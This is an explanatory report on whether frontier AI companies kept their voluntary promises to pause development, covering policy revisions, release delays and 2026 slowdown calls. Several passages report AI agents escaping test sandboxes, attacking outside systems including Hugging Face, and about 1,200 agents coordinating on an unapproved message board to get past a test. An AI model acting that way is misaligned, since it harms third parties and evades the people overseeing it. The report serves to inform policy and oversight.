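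Later that month, Xi Jinping visited Washington and said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks in November on AI's risks and benefits. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the steps important. Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warnings (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, 2026).

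The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean the two sides agreed to discuss AI far beyond human ability.

The channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, a quick call might keep China from mistaking the accident for an attack by the US government. But neither country agreed to slow down, and a channel for reporting incidents doesn't let either one check how fast the other is developing AI.

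## Have companies kept their written promises to stop?

Years before AI executives asked governments to slow everyone down, their companies had put in writing when they would stop on their own. These promises can be used to test the argument that competition keeps a company from slowing down alone. If the argument is right, a company will probably weaken its promise once keeping it might put it at a disadvantage. There is no clear public case of a frontier company reaching the point where it had promised to stop and continuing anyway. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop even if others didn't in February 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have added exceptions that depend on what their rivals do.

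### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter warns that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

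OpenAI's charter obliges it to stop if a rival is careful, whereas most later promises release a company from its commitment if its rivals are careless. This could matter a lot because, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that don't mind who wins have no reason to neglect safety. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause and a cap on investors' returns as ways the company had given itself good incentives. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

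The charter doesn't say who decides whether a rival is careful enough or close enough to AGI, which leaves the judgment to OpenAI. By 2026 someone could argue that Anthropic qualified, since Amodei expected something like AGI within one to three years and his company presents itself as unusually careful. But the clause covers only a project that gets close before OpenAI does, and OpenAI thought it was about to reach AGI itself. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause.

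OpenAI's newer list of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), has no such clause. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This could mean a halt for everyone, including OpenAI, but it is only a forecast, and Altman doesn't say what would trigger a halt. He also promises to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but doesn't mention the charter. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the charter's promise.

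### Promises to stop at a threshold

In 2023, METR proposed another kind of promise, in which a company names a dangerous capability in advance, tests its models for it, and commits to having certain safeguards ready by the time a model reaches it. The company also promises to stop if the safeguards aren't ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published policies of this general kind, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

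Anthropic published the first of these promises in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. A year later, Anthropic still described this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

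OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated each model's risks. The company said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). In May 2024, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. If a model came near a dangerous capability before the protections were ready, the company would either pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

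The same month, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The text makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models, and faces no penalty for getting either wrong. A company could build something very dangerous and still comply with the wording of the commitment by counting only the risk it adds to what its rivals already cause.

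The decision to halt usually rests with the people who would have to explain it to investors. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff advises the chief executive or a delegate, who can decide without waiting for the advice. The board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. Since February 2026, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints board members, must also approve going ahead if the case for it rests largely on the risks that rivals cause anyway. Google DeepMind leaves such decisions to its own governance bodies.

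### How rivals entered the promises

In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its framework around two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In hacking, for example, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

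The new version also says what happens if another company releases or develops such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it

- rigorously confirms what the rival has done,
- judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk,
- announces the change publicly, and
- stays more protective than the rival.

This exception covers the Critical level too. Since the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards, lowering the standard for those safeguards could end the halt sooner. The last condition is weak, because a company needs very few safeguards to be more protective than a rival with none. The condition on overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI judges its own compliance.

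Google DeepMind took a similar position in 2025, writing in its framework that some protections do society little good unless every developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the framework's third version that September. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

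Anthropic widened the exceptions to its promise in stages. The 2023 policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. The 2026 rewrite removed the general promise.

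#### What does Anthropic promise now?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that any developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a powerful state, could use or steal the AI to cause a catastrophe, and that the AI is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic's own plan is to work on better security, keep and analyse logs of its AI development, assess its models' alignment and publish reports on the risks. The plan doesn't require the company to stop if it can't make the argument.

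Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

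Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, or when Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information. Clear evidence about a rival's next model is hard to get while companies keep their best models internal. The promise to match careful competitors would suit an assurance game, but Anthropic needs a way to find out what they are doing.

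The 2026 revision weakened Anthropic's promise to halt even if other developers didn't. By the company's own description, the old policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe it as containing a commitment to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but the new promise still requires less than the old one.

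In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Every company has that freedom. Amodei said in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible to build, but he didn't say what evidence would convince him.

#### The company's reasons

Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

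The policy also says that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to choose between stopping and keeping up with its rivals. This was more honest than maintaining a promise it didn't expect to keep, and it warned governments in advance. It also meant that Anthropic avoided testing whether its rivals would have stopped too.

Anthropic may be too pessimistic about what one company can achieve by slowing down, since doing so still lowers the risk considerably in Gan's model. But the model assumes that its three companies are equally careful. If the most careful one slows down, its rivals are more likely to reach AGI first with worse safeguards, which removes some of that benefit.

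### What happened near the thresholds?

Anthropic first applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established that the model could. The safeguards restricted what the model could say about such weapons and strengthened security around its weights. The policy worked as intended, but the safeguards were ready, so the case didn't test whether Anthropic would have stopped without them.

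On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy that set this threshold.

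Anthropic has since revised the definition of this threshold twice. One way to cross it is for AI to make progress twice as fast as would be expected without AI, and twice as fast as in the best earlier period. If computing power and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold improvement a year, doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. Since July 2026, the definition has also made clear that steady or slowing overall progress doesn't cross the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

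The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic in October is very close to this line, although METR used its own baseline and gave a wide range. The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause if it crossed a threshold like this without the required safeguards. The new one would require it to publish a report and, if the public version left out important information, to get an outside review. Anthropic would have to delay only if it were clearly ahead or knew that all its closest rivals were careful.

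OpenAI's hardest case was Astra. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level in hacking. The company paused some of the work and, according to *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026), tightened restrictions on testing. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger security and monitoring. The new monitoring required about 20% more computing power, and OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

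On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level and set out the safeguards this required. OpenAI released the model two days later. Whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" depends on how one reads the 2025 text, which called for a halt until the company had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI had specified them by the time it formally declared that Astra had reached that level. On one reading, it therefore never had to halt completely, and its partial pause in August was extra caution. On a stricter reading, it should have stopped all work on the model once it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

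The framework supports the looser reading, but the episode shows how little the promise restricts OpenAI. Less than four weeks after first suspecting that its model was at the most dangerous level, the company had decided what safeguards that level needed and judged that it had them. The framework gave no outside body the power to overrule that judgment, though such a body might have agreed with it. OpenAI has since said that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*).

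### Competition or better knowledge?

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. The more charitable reading is that companies wrote the early policies for models nobody had seen, and corrected them as they learned. The timing of Anthropic's revisions lends some support to both readings.

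| What Anthropic changed | Its reason | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: full tests every six months instead of every three | Rushed tests were worse | It had just finished a round of tests three days late |
| March 2025: no more promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels | It would first apply ASL-3 about seven weeks later |
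| May 2025: ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and outsiders were more likely to get around its safeguards | It would first apply ASL-3 eight days later |
| February 2026: no more general promise to halt alone | Careless developers would set the pace | It had said two weeks earlier that the threshold for automated research was hard to rule out |

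Companies tended to loosen requirements just before they would have become harder to meet. That timing can look suspicious, but it is also when a company examines its rules most closely and finds out which ones make no sense. The first three reasons are specific and plausible, and a hurried test is a bad test with or without competition. Some revisions also made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in 2024, and its 2026 reports cover models it uses internally but hasn't released. OpenAI's 2025 revision began tracking self-improvement as a separate danger.

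The February 2026 change is different. Anthropic made it mainly because it had learned that rivals wouldn't bind themselves and governments wouldn't make them, which has nothing to do with how dangerous models are or which safeguards work. If new safety knowledge had been the main reason, the new policy would probably have a better rule for when to halt. Instead, it has no such rule for a close race, which is the situation Anthropic is most likely to face. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already moved in the same direction over the previous year or so. Competition therefore explains the changes to the companies' halting commitments better than improved knowledge does.

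The companies do sometimes hold back. OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra, and in November 2026 Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks for security work that its policy apparently didn't require, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. But these delays lasted weeks. Promises to stop even if rivals continue matter most when the necessary delay is long and a rival is close behind, and the companies have removed those cases from their policies.

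A promise to halt that appears only in a voluntary policy may have little legal force, even in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. Since January 2026, the state has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still amend its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) also published a framework for its legal duties separate from its Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices that go beyond those duties.

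## When have companies held models back, and when have they hurried them out?

Companies' decisions about when to release finished models are another test of whether competition stops them from being careful. Between 2019 and June 2026, AI developers held back several models for safety reasons, for between a few days and about a year. The long delays came when the developer had a lead or when little money was at stake. When rivals were close behind, companies delayed models by days, cut their tests short, or released models before publishing any safety results.

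### GPT-2, 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It released a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, helped write this announcement. The company released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

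OpenAI admitted from the start that other researchers could reproduce its work. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give people time to discuss the dangers. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

Some other developers held back too. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues recounted in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that Hugging Face kept some of its own models private, and that a student in Munich who had planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 changed his mind after talking to researchers. But a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. One developer's restraint can evidently spread, at least among researchers who don't stand to lose much money by it.

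When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That could mean the delay was unnecessary, or that skilled misusers are hard to spot. The last stage probably added little danger, since people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. Soon after the announcement, the digital rights group EFF had complained that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks.

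OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 but kept training larger models. In May 2020 it described GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

### The chatbot race, 2022–23

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022, and that summer Amodei decided not to release it. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* (TIME, 2024) reported that Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described the decision differently, saying that the company had preferred to use Claude for safety research and began to deploy it once it was no longer as far ahead of what the public already had. Anthropic released Claude publicly in March 2023.

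OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about three months after Amodei decided to keep Claude private, and the race started anyway. The New York Times reported the following February that OpenAI's executives had hurried ChatGPT out because they worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. If so, Amodei's decision didn't remove the pressure on OpenAI, because executives can fear a competitor's product without having seen it. Amodei recalled in 2026 that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models", NDTV reported.

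He also called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, and Perrigo thought it had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Even so, the company's valuation had overtaken OpenAI's by June 2026. Anthropic did not keep holding back in this way. Claude 3, which it released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable model available to the public.

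Anthropic may not have been ahead in 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and tested it for about seven months before releasing it on March 14, 2023. By OpenAI's account, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and the company trained the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also hired forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race somewhat, but the company did not delay the release further.

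OpenAI had time for a long round of tests on GPT-4 because no public model came close to it. The seven-month delay also hurt the company less because ChatGPT was already on the market and OpenAI's staff were using GPT-4 for programming and customer support.

Some of the public got GPT-4 before OpenAI officially released it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, put it into a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on February 7, 2023. Microsoft was far behind Google in search and saw a chance to catch up. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". Within days of the launch, the chatbot had threatened users and declared its love to a journalist, and Microsoft limited conversations to five questions.

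Google showed its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021 but kept it from general release, partly because the company worried about accuracy and its reputation. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers declared a "code red". The company announced a chatbot called Bard the day before Microsoft's launch and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on March 21. In April, Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that a senior manager had overruled a risk evaluation that found the chatbot wasn't ready.

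This is the best evidence in the early cases that competition changes behaviour. The same company, with similar technology, held back for well over a year when it had no competitor and then launched within four months of getting one. But Google also learned from ChatGPT that people would put up with a chatbot that made mistakes. That may have made a launch seem less risky for its reputation, though it didn't make Bard more accurate.

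### Less time for tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to finish their tests in about a week to meet the launch date. According to one employee, the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

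OpenAI tested GPT-4o and rated its risk low enough for release under the company's rules, and the model caused no catastrophe. But the order of events is worrying, because a company that sets the launch date first has to fit its tests into the time left, and a tester who finds something alarming on the last day has to ask for the launch to be cancelled.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess new models, after previously giving them months. One person who tested GPT-4 had six months to do so, and said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI was about to release o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Google had just released a strong model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown in January that it could compete at low cost.

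OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. This is a reasonable answer for tests that a computer can score, but automation doesn't obviously help with a danger that takes a skilled person two months to find. Companies had also begun to release models more often, and a small update needs less testing than a large one.

Anthropic faced a similar choice that February. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days from release when senior safety staff warned Amodei that, without the right safeguards, people might use it to help create biological weapons. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the staff offered to work through the night and finish their checks in 72 hours, but Amodei told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." They took almost a week, with help from outside biosecurity experts, decided that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and released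 it slightly late.

Anthropic was trying to keep up with competitors that were rushing out their own models, and was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Amodei called the delay "painful". Doing the job properly had added perhaps four days to the staff's own proposal, which suggests how short a delay can feel painful in a close race. The episode is to Amodei's credit, but the model passed the tests, so he never had to choose between a long delay and a dangerous release.

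### Models without safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and it immediately topped a popular ranking of models. Google published no safety report for about three weeks, and the first one was short and left out much of what outside experts wanted to know. A fuller report followed at the end of April. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that the model was still "experimental". In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking commitments it had made in Seoul, which Google denied.

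Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and presented it as the most capable model in the world. It didn't publish a safety report until August 20, six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for releasing the model without one. xAI had started years after its main rivals and was trying to overtake them, and OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.

Because the reports came late, people used the models for weeks without being able to check whether the tests were late or careless. The delay doesn't prove that they were, since a company can test thoroughly and be slow to write up the results. These two cases are easier to establish than the others because anyone could compare the release and report dates, without relying on a chief executive's memory or an anonymous employee.

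### Mythos and Project Glasswing, 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organizations access to Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking, but did not release it to the public. Through this program, called Project Glasswing, software makers and others could use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. In *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, Revell (2026) linked the project to a warning from Logan Graham that AI could now hack devices and steal money. Graham leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangers in its models.

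The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) helps explain why Mythos worried people. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. No rival had publicly shown a model that could do this when Anthropic announced the project, so the company could delay release without immediately losing customers.

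Of all the delays up to June 2026, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos did the most to prepare people outside the company. Glasswing gave them time to repair software and a tool for doing it, whereas GPT-2's delay gave them time to talk. The restriction was only partly a sacrifice, because it also publicized how capable Mythos was. It was also short, since Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public in June.

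Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it on national security grounds, but later lifted the restrictions. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, before a public launch on July 9. These interventions restricted only who could use the models and didn't stop either company from training new ones.

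### How much effort went into safety?

Besides delaying releases, a company can show caution through the resources it gives safety work. In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

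The promise was hard to check because OpenAI hadn't said how much computing power it had secured or how much the team would get each year. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of its computing power might have become very small. If a company sets aside a fifth of its current chips and its total then doubles every six months, the team's share falls to 5% after one year and less than 0.1% after four.

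For the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3.

| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

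No company scored above D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. xAI had no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. The experts advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff used it widely. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the results as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

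The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and this affects what its Index measures. The indicators include whether a company has endorsed the institute's 2025 statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company can score well by describing hurried tests in detail. The Index is a fair guide to which companies are more open and better organized, but a poor guide to how long they test their models.

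### Do delays depend on a lead?

Here are the five cases of holding back, with the position of rivals at the time.

| Model | How long the public waited | How close rivals were |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9 months | Several groups could copy it, but little money was at stake |
| First Claude | About a year after training | No comparable public chatbot at first |
| GPT-4 | About 7 months after training | No public model was close |
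| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost a week | Several companies were releasing competing models |
| Claude Mythos | About 2 months, until a successor with safeguards | No rival had shown such hacking ability |

The only delay that happened during a close commercial race was by far the shortest. This fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities is only as cautious as its lead allows. Google's long wait before releasing Bard also fits, since it ended when a competitor appeared.

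The longest delays are also the oldest, so another possible explanation is that companies now hold models back for less time simply because models improve faster. A nine-month delay was already long in 2019 and could span several generations of models in 2026. Mythos suggests that the lead matters as well, because Anthropic kept it from the public for about two months even though the whole industry was moving much faster than when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. With only five cases, we can't confidently separate the two explanations.

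Companies in the lead don't always wait, either. OpenAI was among the leaders when it hurried out GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the top-ranked model during the weeks it had no safety report. Both leads were small, and each company had reason to think its lead wouldn't last. Companies that were behind also hurried, including Microsoft in search and xAI. In all of these launches, a rival was close enough that a few weeks seemed important.

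All five delays affected release, and none is known to have slowed the training of the next model. OpenAI kept scaling up after GPT-2 and used GPT-4 internally while testing it. Anthropic had a successor to Mythos ready within about two months. Holding these models back protected the public from misuse, at least for a time, but did little to slow progress towards AGI. *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that some pauses since July 2026 have affected training as well. The November delay described in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) again affected release.

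### Which cases never reach the public?

Companies announced all five delays themselves. Outsiders identified most of the hurried launches, either because employees spoke to journalists or because a report was missing. Companies have good reason to publicize their caution and little reason to announce that they cut tests short, so this list can't show how often each happens. Suppose companies delayed 10 models for safety reasons and hurried 30. If they publicized 8 of the delays and employees leaked 8 of the hurried launches, the public record would show equal numbers of each.

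Differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. Three of the five delays were Anthropic's. It may be more careful than its rivals, which would match its grade in the Index, or it may talk about its caution more because its reputation depends on it. Two of the worst reports about testing concern OpenAI, but it has also had many unhappy former employees and much press attention. The cases include no Chinese developers. DeepSeek, for instance, has published no safety framework to compare its conduct with.

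Public accounts can also understate how cautious companies are. A company may spend an extra week on tests and never mention it, and journalists have little reason to write about a launch that went as it should. Delays have mixed causes, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if a company presented an engineering problem as caution. Bloomberg Businessweek noted in 2025 that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all fallen behind schedule with their largest models. The companies stayed in the race despite missing their own dates, so they could probably have survived safety delays of similar length.

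Selective reporting probably explains how many delays are on the list better than it explains how long they lasted. Holding a model back for months while a rival was about to overtake it would be the most impressive story a company could tell, so companies had strong reasons to publicize any such case. There is none among the well-known delays up to June 2026.

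## What did the leading companies do after calling for a slowdown in 2026?

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that the industry should slow down. OpenAI twice stopped part of its most advanced training, though the first stop came before this appeal and followed an accident. Anthropic put off its next large training run by at least six weeks. As far as outsiders know, none of the earlier delays, up to June 2026, had slowed the training of a new model. But the stops lasted weeks rather than months, and both companies went on building stronger models.

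### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, agents escaped the test and attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI disclosed this on July 21. The day before, it had described a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped from a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

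About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). It had seemed that only one or two were involved until METR's findings came out on August 26, together with OpenAI's own report. About 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files about how to get past the test.

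The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but it changed minds because large numbers of agents cooperated for days to attack targets that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei warned against dismissing it as one company's failure and thought every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

Other companies had also had smaller incidents. Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests after someone accidentally left them connected to the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organization's system because of a configuration mistake by an outside testing company.

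Not everyone concluded that AI should slow down. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thought the attack proved that no company could solve AI safety in secret, and wanted defenders everywhere to have broad access to AI. OpenAI argued that models good at hacking could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers did.

### What did employees and executives ask for?

The employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* also came out in July. The number of signatories has since grown from 1,171 to 1,386. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Amodei also signed. None of the first 20 people listed works at xAI.

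The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for deliberate pacing. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, so a chief scientist could sign without delaying any models. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would provide "much-needed time", but that no one was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, was more cautious and warned that a bad implementation "can make things worse".

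In the second week of September, an Anthropic employee publicly resigned and warned of possible doom. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) described a surge of outrage among the public and in Congress. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would host embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to doing so. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments, including during training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside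 banks.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier", and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz reported no promise from either man to train the next model more slowly. Musk had little to lose by agreeing, because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres and xAI has been trying to catch up with companies that would have to slow down.

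Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was among the leaders who had already publicly supported the ability to slow down, as Google researcher Stephanie Chan noted in her comment on the July statement. If Google had that ability, it would still decide when to use it.

### What did OpenAI and Anthropic slow down?

Between them, the two companies tried all four ways of slowing down: delaying training, internal deployment or release, and moving resources to safety.

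| What they slowed or moved | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Some training for two weeks after the July attack; its largest planned run until August 28; its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 | Some training before September; its next pretraining run from November to January at the earliest |
| Internal deployment | Work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research |
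| Release | Astra, while it strengthened safeguards | New frontier models, until it is better at blocking misuse |
| Staff and computing power | Extra computing power for monitoring | About 150 product engineers from April, then dozens of technical staff, then more than 100 others |

#### OpenAI's two pauses

Right after the July attack, OpenAI suspended research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with access to the internet, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this pause on August 18, apparently after the pause had ended. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays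 to frontier research".

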